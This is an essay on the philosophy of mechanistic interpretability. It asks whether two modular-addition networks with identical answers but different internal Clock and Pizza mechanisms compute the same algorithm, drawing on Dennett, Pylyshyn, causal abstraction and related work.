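Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that exists whether or not they look for it. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. "The decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", he writes, but whether the stance would succeed is an objective matter.

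The reply also applies to networks. Someone could calculate every weighted sum in Model A and predict all its answers without noticing that it adds. That person would have no reason to expect Model B, which has different weights, to give the same answers. Someone who knew that both networks add could immediately predict that their answers would match, and they would match even if nobody predicted it.

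This shows that a pattern can exist without an observer, but observers may still have to choose between patterns. In "Real Patterns", Dennett accepts that two interpretations can be about equally good overall yet disagree about particular cases. On his view, no deeper fact then makes one of them correct, and observers choose on practical grounds. Model B may be an example. Zhong and colleagues treated the variation of its logits with a + b as an imperfection, but another interpreter could treat it as part of the pattern and describe a different algorithm.

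Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes. He also complains that Dennett avoids explaining exactly how beliefs relate to the physical levels below them. For small networks, researchers can partly provide this kind of explanation, as Yip and colleagues did when they showed how individual neurons combine to double an angle.

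Dennett suggests that a high-level model is a compressed description of a system's detailed behavior. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) questions this idea, arguing that it does not fit data scientists' practice well. The addition rule is an unusually easy case for Dennett because it reproduces every answer exactly. The formulas for the logits are only approximate, so how good they look depends on the precision the interpreter demands.

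Dennett also distinguishes the pattern in what people do from any matching pattern in their brains that might produce it. He considers the first beyond reasonable doubt and the second a promising hypothesis. Researchers have found internal patterns of this kind, including circles and doubled angles, in networks trained on modular addition. A behavior-only interpretationist can accept these as discoveries about how the networks work, but would say that Model A would still be adding modulo 59 even if researchers had found only a table of answers inside it.

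## Realism: internal causal structure settles what is computed

A realist would say that Model A and a stored table of its answers compute differently, because Model A works out the answers from points on circles and the table is only used to look them up. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn calls such systems weakly equivalent, because they compute the same function. Strong equivalence also requires that they use the same algorithm.

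### Why the right answers are not enough

Pylyshyn wanted models of the mind to be strongly equivalent to it. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he points out that computers do arithmetic in binary, with special-purpose operations that nobody learns at school. So a program can get the same sums right as a child without explaining how the child adds. In *Rules and Representations* (1988), he credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with bringing this kind of scientific realism back to psychology.

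He illustrates the difference with two questions about a calculator. We would explain why its printing is faint by referring to its electrical or mechanical parts. But to explain why it takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, although it adds large numbers as quickly as small ones, we have to describe its method. Two calculators could display the same logarithms but need different explanations of their timing.

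Pylyshyn also argues that predicting behavior is not the same as explaining it. He imagines a sealed box that sends out electrical pulses. A double spike usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. A program that reproduces this behavior would be easy to write but would reveal almost nothing about how the box works. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, and the order of the spikes follows the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted French, the regularity would disappear, even with the same wiring.

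Similar caution applies to circles in a network. Modular addition is itself circular, and Wang and colleagues found other patterns in networks trained on a different task. Two networks may therefore both have circles because they learned the same task, however each combines the points on its circle.

### Evidence for strong equivalence

Critics objected that psychologists can observe only behavior, so they can never get beyond weak equivalence. Pylyshyn replied that some behavior is evidence about the process behind other behavior. A theory has to reproduce a person's answers to a set of problems, and the time each answer takes is evidence of how the person reached it. A program that printed the right response time with each answer would not explain that time. To explain it, the program would have to take longer on harder problems because it went through more steps.

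Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, sorts the evidence for strong equivalence into relative complexity, errors and intermediate states. Relative complexity is how the amount of work varies from one input to another. The comparison is relative because total time also depends on the speed of the machine. In an example from Pylyshyn, a computer that can fetch an item by name finds it in roughly the same number of steps however long the list is. A Turing machine, which keeps its symbols in a line on a tape, can imitate this procedure, but the number of steps then grows with the square of the number of items. Pylyshyn calls two programs complexity-equivalent if their use of time and other resources varies with the input in the same way. He considers this necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient.

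Errors can reveal steps that correct answers don't. A child who says that 52 − 38 is 26 may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. Pylyshyn cites research that explained many seemingly random mistakes in children's subtraction by assuming that the children followed detailed but faulty rules like this one. To learn about intermediate states, psychologists ask people to think aloud while they solve a problem. People sometimes invent a justification afterwards, and they also leave steps out, so a step missing from the record may still have happened.

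Response times can also be interpreted in more than one way, as Dawson notes about experiments on memory. People take longer to say whether a digit was on a memorized list when the list is longer. They could be checking the digits one by one, or checking them all at once but more slowly, because a limited capacity is divided among more digits. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that none of the usual evidence can decide between computational models unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. If so, psychologists would have to study the brain as well as behavior.

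### The counterparts in a network

Researchers can look for such correspondences directly in small networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe a network's internal states exactly and change any of them at any stage.

Response times don't help identify a network's algorithm here, because the network performs the same multiplications and additions for every sum. The nearest counterpart is how the number of circles grows with the modulus, but this compares networks trained for different moduli. Even true complexity equivalence would not be enough to show that two networks use the same algorithm.

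The intact networks make no errors, so researchers have to cause some, which they can do with circle isolation. Like the child's 26, Model A's errors under circle isolation point to a specific step, the averaging of two points.

Logits are more like response times than answers, since they provide evidence about the process. This is a problem for Zhong and colleagues, who define the Pizza by a pattern in the logits. A table of all 205,379 of Model A's logits would have that pattern without averaging anything. Conversely, Yip and colleagues' main network uses a Pizza internally but produces Clock-like logits. A realist should therefore treat the pattern as evidence of a Pizza and define the algorithm by its internal steps.

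### Explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this preference for internal steps into a standard for interpretability research. They hold that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behavior, made up of computations over its learned representations. They call this the ur-explanation, and they say researchers should try to extract it rather than accept any account that predicts the right outputs.

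An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that, over a given range of inputs, the intermediate states it describes at each layer closely match the network's activations there. "It adds modulo 59" is behaviorally faithful to both Model A and Model B but describes no intermediate states. The Clock describes them, but it explains Model B's first layer of neurons poorly, because the activations there form a disc rather than the circle the Clock implies.

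A realist needs an explanation to match more than a network's activations, because the network may contain a state that it never uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation to match the network's causal structure at each stage, which researchers can check only by intervening on the network.

They concede that the best explanation depends partly on what people want to do with it, which sounds interpretationist. A rough account may be enough to steer a network, while a safety guarantee needs a precise one. This is compatible with realism if people's purposes determine only how much detail an explanation needs, and the network's structure determines whether the details are correct. Their standard compares an explanation with one network, layer by layer, so it doesn't determine when two networks share an algorithm. It therefore doesn't settle McCracken and colleagues' claim that networks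 with different numbers of layers all follow the aCRT.

### The argument from Model A and Model B

The realist argument from the case has three premises:

1. Model A and Model B give the same answer to each of the 3,481 possible questions.
2. They differ in internal steps that researchers can measure and alter.
3. Those differences explain facts that the table of answers does not, such as why Model A fails on particular sums when it has only one circle.
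4. There is therefore a fact about what each network computes beyond the table of answers.

The argument has a gap, because a behavior-only interpretationist could accept all three premises and reply that the networks differ in how they work, not in what they compute. The realist has to add that a difference in steps of this kind is a difference in computation. One reason to think so is that the explanation of Model A's failures involves positions, midpoints and angles but no facts about the chip, so it would still hold if Model A ran on different hardware.

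A whole-system interpretationist can also accept the conclusion, but disagrees with the realist about what makes it true that Model A averages points. The interpretationist thinks it is true because it belongs to the best overall description of the evidence. The realist thinks this description predicts well because Model A really does average points, and would have done so even if a shorter description had predicted just as well.

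The two one-algorithm papers challenge different parts of the argument. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues challenge premise 2 by finding that the first-layer neurons of both models form a disc. If the models also process the disc in the same way, they lack the internal difference on which the argument depends. McCracken and colleagues can accept that networks combine the two points differently, because they treat this as a detail within one algorithm. They therefore challenge the added premise that such a difference is a difference in computation.

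Circle isolation still supports premise 2, because only Model A showed weak spots when circles were isolated. But if stronger companion circles protect Model B from weak spots, the two networks may take the same steps and differ only in how much weight they give each one.

Zhong and colleagues disagree with McCracken and colleagues about whether these particular networks are strongly equivalent, but realism doesn't depend on who is right. A realist can make the same argument with a stored table in place of Model B. Editing the table's entry for 40 + 30 changes one answer, while changing Model A's embedding of 30 can affect all 117 sums that contain 30. Nobody in the debate doubts that the table and Model A differ internally. McCracken and colleagues also look inside networks to find out which algorithm they run, so their conclusion, if correct, would be the kind of discovery realists expect.

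### Which internal differences count

Realism seems to imply that too many networks compute different things. Networks that start from different random weights end up with different weights, and so different internal causal structures. Even within one network, swapping two neurons along with all their connections would change the wiring but leave every logit unchanged. If each of these differences counted as a difference in computation, practically every network would compute something different, and the universality hypothesis would be false for a trivial reason.

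Pylyshyn answers with a functional architecture, the set of basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. Two systems run the same algorithm if they go through the same basic operations in the same way, whatever physical parts carry them out. Swapping a network's neurons therefore doesn't change its algorithm, and neither does spreading the same waves over more neurons, as Sager and colleagues did.

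The result depends on which operations count as basic. If a program always performs three operations in a row, Pylyshyn allows another program to do the same work in one. He doesn't allow this for a loop that repeats more often for some inputs than for others, because a single operation of constant length would hide how the work varies. Under his test, two searches through the same list are different algorithms if they go through it in different orders, although many computer scientists would call them the same algorithm.

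For the Clock and the Pizza, the difficult case is the operation of combining two points on a circle. The aCRT template does not specify how a group of neurons does this, so it in effect treats the operation as basic. One reason to object is a warning Pylyshyn takes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, that a description is superficial if the essential problem solving happens inside one of its operations. These networks get from two numbers to their sum by combining the points, so an account that does not explain how they do so leaves out much of what someone would want to know about how they add.

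Newell and Simon also warned that when a description is too detailed, individual steps look arbitrary because the reason for them lies in a larger plan. The output weights of a single neuron in Yip and colleagues' network would look arbitrary because they make sense only as part of a whole group of neurons that approximates an integral. This suggests a level of description between the single neuron and the aCRT, where "average the points" and "double the angle" are steps.

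Pylyshyn's further test for basic operations in people is that they must not change with what a person believes or wants. When people imagine a yellow filter sliding over a red one, for example, they can make the overlap any color they like, so he attributes the color they report to their knowledge rather than to a fixed mechanism. A network trained only on modular addition has no evident beliefs or goals to vary, so realists need some other test for it. Pylyshyn also says that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions picks out the basic operations, and that they depend partly on the theory. A realist who follows him has to accept that causal structure settles which algorithm a system runs only after a theory has specified what counts as a step.

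Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, as organs contain cells, and Williams and colleagues think the most useful level depends on the aims of the research. A realist can accept this if the causal structure determines what is computed at each level. Model A and Model B could then share an algorithm at the level of the aCRT but differ at a finer level. Pylyshyn would want more, because although he agrees that several levels of description are useful, he thinks psychology needs a principled basic level to connect its generalizations to a mechanism.

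### From algorithms to contents and beliefs

Someone can be a realist about algorithms without being a realist about what a system's internal states stand for. Addition modulo 58 and multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 59 look the same when arbitrary symbols replace the numbers, so two people could intend different tasks and still train networks with exactly the same weights. If one network represents addition and the other multiplication, the difference can't come from their internal structure.

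Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that carries it) from its content (what it represents). Clock and Pizza are hypotheses about vehicles and how they affect one another. To draw conclusions about content, a realist needs a further premise about what connects the vehicles to numbers, which might be the way people use the symbols.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about it, the system must be able to use that information, using it must enable behavior that is robust to small changes in circumstances, and the state must play a causal role in that behavior. Model A's points on a circle plausibly meet all four conditions for representing the input symbol. Yetman leaves open whether such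 states amount to concepts, knowledge or beliefs.

Jerry Fodor was also a realist about beliefs. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he held that beliefs and desires are internal states with causal powers, that beliefs can be true or false and desires satisfied or unsatisfied, and that common sense is mostly right about them. Suppose we say that a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. For Fodor, this explanation describes real causes inside her. Dennett would count it as true if it belongs to an interpretation that predicts her behavior well enough.

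Fodor's view combines two doctrines, which he distinguishes in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*. According to the representational theory of mind, having a belief means standing in a certain relation to a mental representation. According to the computational theory, mental processes respond only to the form of these representations, not their meaning. A network could fit the computational theory without having beliefs. In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor also placed computation one level below belief, as the mechanism that makes the laws of psychology hold. Two people can therefore both believe that 7 + 5 = 12 and have reached that belief by different methods.

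Ned Block defends a related claim about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The claim, called psychologism, is that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could therefore behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent. His main example is an imaginary machine that stores every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds one that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thinks this machine would converse like a person but have no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence came from the programmers who wrote the conversations. The machine is an extreme case because it only looks up replies, so someone could accept Block's argument and still think that a system would be equally intelligent whether it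 used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm to add.

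## How far the behavior is identical

The behavior-only interpretationist and the realist both assume that Model A and Model B behave alike. The two networks do give the same top answer to every question, but they give different logits and respond differently to noise and damage.

### The same top answer

The top answers match partly because Zhong and colleagues dropped every network that got a test sum wrong. The match also follows from the two formulas, in which each circle's score for candidate c is cos w(a + b − c) times a factor. The factor is always 1 in the Clock and |cos(w(a − b)/2)| in the Pizza. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, so the Pizza's factor is never zero. The right answer therefore scores highest on every circle and in any sum of circles. With exact arithmetic, an ideal Pizza would get all 3,481 sums right even with a single circle.

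### The same logits

The formulas differ in how far the right answer leads. Take Model A's three main circles, give them equal weight, and ask for 0 + 26:

| | Ideal Pizza | Ideal Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Circle with k = 17 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Circle with k = 3 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Circle with k = 44 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Total for the right answer, 26 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Total for the best wrong answers, 6 and 46 | 0.82 | 1.94 |
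| Lead of the right answer | 0.07 | 1.06 |

The Clock and the Pizza both output 26 and rank 6 and 46 next, but 26's lead over them is about 14 times as large in the Clock. After that the rankings differ, with 22 and 30 next in the Clock and 7 and 45 next in the Pizza.

When the two inputs are equal, all three factors are 1, so the Pizza's logits are the same as the Clock's. The Clock's total for the right answer is always 3. The Pizza's averages about 1.9 over all sums and, for these circles, is lowest when the inputs are 26 apart.

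Trained networks differ less clearly than the formulas do. If we plot one frequency's contribution to the logits, an ideal Clock puts all pairs (a, b) with the same sum at one point on a circle, and an ideal Pizza spreads them along a line from near the center to the rim. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report a ring with some width for transformers with learned attention and for those with uniform attention. They attribute the width to the difference between a and b, but two rings can have very different widths, so the difference between a and b may matter more in one kind of network than in the other.

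Companion circles can also make a Pizza's confidence nearly constant, as in the main network of Yip and colleagues. If each of the three circles had a companion at 0.42 times its strength, the right answer would score 1.82 for 0 + 26 and 1.74 for two equal inputs.

Requiring identical logits would be too strict. Doubling all of Model A's output weights and biases would double every logit without changing any answer, and few people would call the result a new algorithm. Zhong and colleagues allow for this by rescaling logits to a common mean and variance before comparing them with a formula. McCracken and colleagues found that deeper networks gave the right answer a larger lead even though they learned fewer frequencies. They suggest that later layers repeat the work of the first, which raises the right answer's score further. In their view, shallow and deep networks still follow the same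 abstract algorithm, so a difference in confidence alone would not show that two networks use different algorithms.

### Sampling and noise

The difference in confidence would affect the answers if the network chose them at random, with probabilities set by its logits. The usual method, softmax, gives each candidate a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they stay the same if the same amount is added to every logit. Multiplying every logit by the same number changes the differences, and therefore the probabilities.

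If training had made each circle's maximum contribution 10 instead of 1, the ideal Clock would sample a wrong answer to 0 + 26 about once in 11,000 tries. The ideal Pizza would sample the right answer only 44 percent of the time, and the wrong answers 6 and 46 about 21 percent of the time each. For two equal inputs, the Pizza would be as reliable as the Clock.

Noise has a similar effect even if the network always picks the top answer. On the original scale, each circle contributes at most 1 to a logit. If we added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each logit, 6 and 46 would each score higher than 26 about 30 percent of the time in the Pizza. In the Clock, this would practically never happen.

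Trained networks usually have much larger leads than these examples. Zhong and colleagues report an average loss of about 0.0000006 for a Pizza network with two layers of neurons and no attention. At that loss, sampling would produce a wrong answer at most about once in 1.6 million draws, averaged over the sums. Raising the temperature (dividing all the logits by a large number before sampling) would make errors more common.

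### Whether logits count as behavior

If the network's answers were sampled from its output probabilities, someone could estimate the differences between the logits by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. This is a good reason to treat logits as behavior, because that person would not need to look inside the network.

A behavior-only interpretationist who accepts this can tell Model A from Model B. Premise 4, that the two models give the same answers, would still be true, but those answers would no longer be all the admissible evidence. The interpretationist could even accept Zhong and colleagues' definition of the Pizza by its pattern in the logits, but would then have to group Yip and colleagues' main network with the Clocks.

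The interpretationist could instead exclude the logits from the network's behavior, on the grounds that the task asks for a number from 0 to 58 and a network that always picks the top candidate outputs nothing else. On this view, the logits are an intermediate state, and adding a sampler creates a different system. This position is coherent, but it makes what counts as behavior depend on what someone attaches to the last layer. The weights are the same whether the user picks the top answer or samples, so the interpretationist has to explain why the user's choice should change what the network computes. They could appeal to the interpreter's purposes, in the spirit of Dennett's view, but that would not help against someone whose purpose is to predict the logits.

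Whether logits count as behavior matters less to realists. If they do, Model A and Model B are no longer an example of identical behavior with different internals. But a realist can still compare Model A with a stored table of its logits, which would give the same answers as Model A under any method of choosing them.

### The same response to damage

The table and Model A would respond differently to damage. Models A and B also respond differently from each other, since under circle isolation only Model A fails when the two inputs differ by particular amounts.

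An ideal Pizza makes no errors even with one circle, so these failures require some noise, and the formula predicts how little is enough. On a single circle, the right answer leads by 0.0057 in the Clock. In the Pizza, it leads by that much only when the inputs are equal, and by just 0.00015 for the most nearly opposite pairs. Small imperfections can therefore make the answers for those pairs wrong while leaving others correct.

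McCracken and colleagues tested a milder kind of damage on an MLP trained modulo 91. For one frequency at a time, they multiplied each of its neurons' weights by a random factor, typically between about 0.8 and 1.25. The loss stayed stable, which shows that the network tolerates imprecise weights, but the test did not compare a Clock with a Pizza. Applying the same noise to Model A and Model B and recording which sums fail first would be a fairer comparison than circle isolation, because the researcher would not have to choose which components to keep.

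A behavior-only interpretationist can reply that a damaged network is a different network, so its errors are not part of the original's behavior. The realist will answer that Model A's errors under damage depend on steps the intact network also takes. We reason this way about people too, when we use a tired person's mistakes to work out how they do arithmetic.

Circle isolation differs from fatigue, however, because anyone can observe a tired person from the outside. The networks receive whole symbols, so researchers can't blur the question slightly and have to change something inside the network instead. An interpretationist who counts responses to every possible internal change as behavior has in effect admitted the network's whole causal structure as evidence, which is the whole-system version of interpretationism. To remain a separate view, the behavior-only version has to exclude at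 least some of these responses.

### Similar structure with useless answers

Networks with similar internal structure can also behave very differently. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* studied MLPs with 256 ReLU neurons that learned addition modulo 97 from 30 percent of the sums. In some runs, up to 30 percent of the training answers were replaced with random wrong numbers. The study repeated every condition with 15 random starts.

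In the networks trained on correct answers, the input weights of most neurons followed a square wave, which jumps between two values. The output weights of these neurons followed a wave of the same frequency, whose phase was the sum of the two input phases, as in a simple neuron. Switching off the other neurons hardly changed accuracy.

The study then built an idealized copy of each network. For each neuron, it extracted one frequency and three phases, then replaced the input weights with perfect square waves and the output weights with a perfect cosine. The table gives accuracy on unseen sums. "Early" copies come from the point where a network first reproduced 99 percent of its training labels, including the incorrect ones.

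| Wrong training answers | Trained network | Idealized copy, end of training | Idealized copy, early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% | 85.20% |
| 10% | 55.18% | 99.45% | 84.04% |
| 20% | 5.23% | 98.47% | 78.03% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.82% | 67.60% |

At 30 percent noise, the trained networks did worse than random guessing, which would get about 1 percent right. But their idealized copies were nearly as accurate as the idealized copies of the networks that had learned to add.

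Much of this success comes from the idealization. The procedure reduces each neuron's 291 weights to four numbers, most of which could have been different. The study also built networks from scratch with random input phases and evenly spread frequencies, and set each output phase to the sum of the input phases. At the same width, these reached 98.5 percent, better than the copies of the noisiest networks. The trained network therefore has to provide only the relation between the phases, not particular frequencies or phases. The procedure makes the waves clean and discards everything else, including whatever the network had memorized.

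The procedure cannot create that relation, since copies made from random weights scored only about 1 percent. In the noisy networks, the relation held almost exactly among the strongly periodic neurons, although fewer neurons were strongly periodic as noise increased. The copies also gave every neuron the same amplitude and no bias, but this made little difference at the end of training. With the learned amplitudes and biases restored, accuracy at 30 percent noise was still 95.1 percent.

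The accuracy of the early copies depends more on the idealization. Restoring the learned amplitudes and biases lowered it from 85.2 to 55.2 percent without noise, and from 67.6 to 46.5 percent at 30 percent noise. In three further runs without noise, only 16 percent of the neurons at this stage had the same strongest frequency in all of their three sets of weights. The idealization still gives each neuron a single frequency, so it creates some of the order it is meant to reveal. The evidence that the algorithm is present before grokking is therefore stronger for the finished noisy networks than for the early ones.

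Networks with tanh neurons gave the reverse result. They got 99.6 percent of unseen sums right, but their idealized copies got only 0.8 percent right. The networks' output phases either equaled the sum of the input phases or differed from it by half a turn, and the copies did not reproduce whatever the networks did to compensate. So a copy's score, high or low, does not show whether the network itself can add.

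A behavior-only interpretationist can simply say that the noisy networks do not add and that their clean copies are different networks that do. A realist also has to explain how part of a network can have the structure of an adding procedure while the rest outweighs its result. The realist could say that the network contains the procedure but fails to use it, or that it runs the procedure and then overrides the result. These are different causal claims, and building a clean copy does not test either one. To test them, researchers would have to remove the memorized component from the noisy network itself and check whether the rest gives the right answers.

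## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

McCracken and colleagues use the example of breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether the program stores the points it has yet to visit in a linked list or a queue. Either way, it visits points in the order it found them. If the program uses a stack instead, which returns the newest point first, it follows one path as far as it can before trying another. Textbooks list this as a separate algorithm, depth-first search, although the change may affect only one line of code and both programs visit every reachable point.

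Order matters in search because search algorithms are named for it. Modular addition has no agreed feature for telling algorithms apart. The aCRT template doesn't specify how a network combines two points on a circle, so two networks that do this differently still count as running the same algorithm. If the description includes the combining step, they count as running different ones.

We could make the template even looser, for example "turn the inputs into an internal state, score each candidate and output the best one", but a stored table of answers fits that description too. Sun and Toneva (2026) describe the two extremes in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. A description with a single step from input to output fits every network that computes the function, so all correct adders would count as running the same algorithm, while a description that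 includes every weight fits only one network. Sun and Toneva conclude that we have to choose a level of detail before asking whether two networks share an algorithm.

### Four possible criteria

One criterion for running the same algorithm is computing the same intermediate quantities. The ideal Clock and Pizza algorithms differ by this criterion, since only the Pizza computes a midpoint. The trained networks are harder to tell apart, because the first-layer neurons of both Model A and Model B form a disc.

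Another is whether they use the same operations. Zhong and colleagues say that the Clock requires multiplication and the Pizza only absolute values, but the two are closely related. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, anyone who can square numbers can multiply them. The Pizza uses |x + y| − |x − y| and |x| − |y|, which are differences of the same kind with absolute values in place of squares. If x and y are the coordinates of the midpoint, using squares in the second expression gives

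x² − y² = ¼(cos 2wa + cos 2wb) + ½ cos w(a + b)

The last term is what the Clock gets by multiplying, and the other two each depend on only one input. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the result is −0.375 + 0.433 = 0.058. A network that averaged the points and then squared the coordinates would therefore compute the Clock's product by the Pizza's method. Whether it uses the same operations as the Clock depends on whether squaring counts as multiplication.

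The number of frequencies is a poor criterion. It varied among Nanda and colleagues' networks with their random starting weights, but few people would call a Clock with four circles a different algorithm from a Clock with five. It also can't separate the networks in dispute, because those with learned attention and those with uniform attention need about the same number.

Errors under damage distinguish Model A from Model B, but a difference in errors can also reflect redundancy. Zhong and colleagues describe the use of several circles as error correction, so one network could survive damage better than another even if each of its circles works in the same way. The kind of error is therefore better evidence of the algorithm than the number of errors. Model A's errors fall on sums whose inputs are nearly opposite, as the Pizza formula predicts.

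### Copying a state from one sum to another

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more systematic test in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). A researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a series of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and matches each variable to a part of the network's internal state. This matching is called an alignment. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing any of those parts has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

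The usual way of making such a change is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had for a different input. For a Clock with a single circle on the 12-hour clock, it works like this:

1. Run the network on 10 + 3. It answers 1.
2. Run it on 4 + 5 and record the state that should encode the sum, which is a point at 270°.
3. Run it on 10 + 3 again, but replace the corresponding state, a point at 30°, with the recorded one.
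4. Let the network finish. If the state encodes a + b as the algorithm requires, the answer is now 9.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of sums. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces a method that searches for the combination of neurons that represents it. In one network, the method found an alignment with 100 percent accuracy. The paper concludes that the remaining difference between the network and the algorithm is "one of implementation". McCracken and colleagues see the difference between the Clock and the Pizza the same way. But such a conclusion holds only for a particular alignment, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023)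 states.

A Pizza network would also pass the test above. The midpoint of 4 and 5 lies at 135°, and doubling that angle gives 270°, the position of 9. Copying the midpoint from one run to the other therefore changes the answer to 9, just as copying the Clock's point does.

Copying only one of several circles would be more informative. Suppose that an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza both have Model A's three main circles, with equal weights and p = 59. Each runs on 5 + 5, but with the state for the k = 17 circle copied from a run on 0 + 26. In the Clock, the copied circle counts as much as each of the other two. It scores 26 highest and they score 10 highest, but the total is highest for 30, the answer to neither sum. In the Pizza, 0 and 26 are nearly opposite on the copied circle, so their midpoint is close to the center and adds almost nothing to any score, and the answer remains 10.

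Companion circles complicate this test. If each circle in the Pizza had a companion with 0.42 times its strength, and the researcher copied the companion too, the Pizza would also output 30. The researcher would then have to copy each circle and its companion separately to tell the networks apart.

Neither Zhong and colleagues nor McCracken and colleagues report an interchange intervention, though both teams changed their networks in other ways. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses interchange interventions to study cyclic addition in the language model Llama, so the method can be used on much larger networks than Models A and B. The paper concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

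### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Causal abstraction requires a researcher to propose an algorithm first. Sun and Toneva try to find out whether two networks share an interpretation, meaning an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, without specifying that interpretation. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

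Nobody can list every such network, so their procedure, called Congruity, uses samples. It makes variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behavior on the task, then checks whether the network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of states are similar if weighted sums of each can closely reproduce the other. If the network's states are always closer to its variant's, the score is 0. If they are closer to the variant's half the time and to the other network's half the time, the score is 1 and the procedure treats the interpretations as equivalent.

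Sun and Toneva first tested this on a task where they knew which algorithm each network ran. Given ten numbers, a network had to decide whether they were the numbers from 1 to 10 in some order. They wrote six procedures and built 100 transformers for each, with different sizes and weights. Four of the procedures began by sorting the list. One of these then checked whether odd and even numbers alternated. The other two procedures looked for duplicates without sorting, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list. This turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 0, 1, which has no duplicates, and 1, 2, 2 into 0, 1, 1, which has one.

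Pairs of networks that ran the same procedure had high scores. Pairs that ran different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting network and a duplicate-finding network averaged 0.01. The score captured degrees of similarity, but it does not determine whether the four sorting procedures are four algorithms or four versions of one.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Other researchers had found that the Pythia models share a mechanism that differs from GPT-2's. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they can only guess why.

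A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 across all words and punctuation, and significantly higher for closing brackets and for the punctuation that ends a sentence. The researchers had expected the higher scores because both depend heavily on grammar. Unlike the first two experiments, this one had no independent analysis to check the result against.

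Sun and Toneva did not try the procedure on modular addition, and it would probably need changes to work on it. Over the numbers from 0 to p − 1, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so no weighted sum of waves at frequency 17 reproduces a wave at frequency 14. Two Clocks with different frequencies would therefore look like different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues avoid this problem by renaming the numbers separately for each frequency. The procedure would also treat a disc and a torus as different, because weighted sums cannot turn the disc back into the torus, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count them as one pattern.

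### Shuffling as a second case

Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks that combine permutations, or ways of rearranging a set of objects. Three balls in three cups can be shuffled in six ways, including leaving them where they are, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same result as one of the six. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Addition modulo p is also a group, but with shuffles the order can matter. Swapping the balls in cups 1 and 2 and then those in cups 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps in the reverse order.

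The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as the two combined. Most of the research uses five objects, which gives 120 possible shuffles and 14,400 pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for example, trains on 40 percent of those pairs and tests on the other 8,640.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks multiply matrices. If we place the three cups at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which we can write as a 2 × 2 table of numbers. Multiplying the tables for two shuffles gives the table for the combined shuffle. In their account, the network looks up the two tables and multiplies them. To compare the product with each candidate answer, it multiplies the product by the table that reverses the candidate, then adds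 up the diagonal of the result. The sum is 2 for the right answer, 0 for the three candidates that differ from it by a swap and −1 for the two that differ by a rotation.

For modular addition, every table is a rotation and the score is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

In their main network for five objects, Chughtai and colleagues found two sets of tables, one made of 4 × 4 tables and the other of a single number for each permutation, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The scores from these two sets explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits, and discarding the rest lowered the loss by 70 percent. Other networks differed in which sets they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles,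 and against strong universality, in which they share the same features and circuits.

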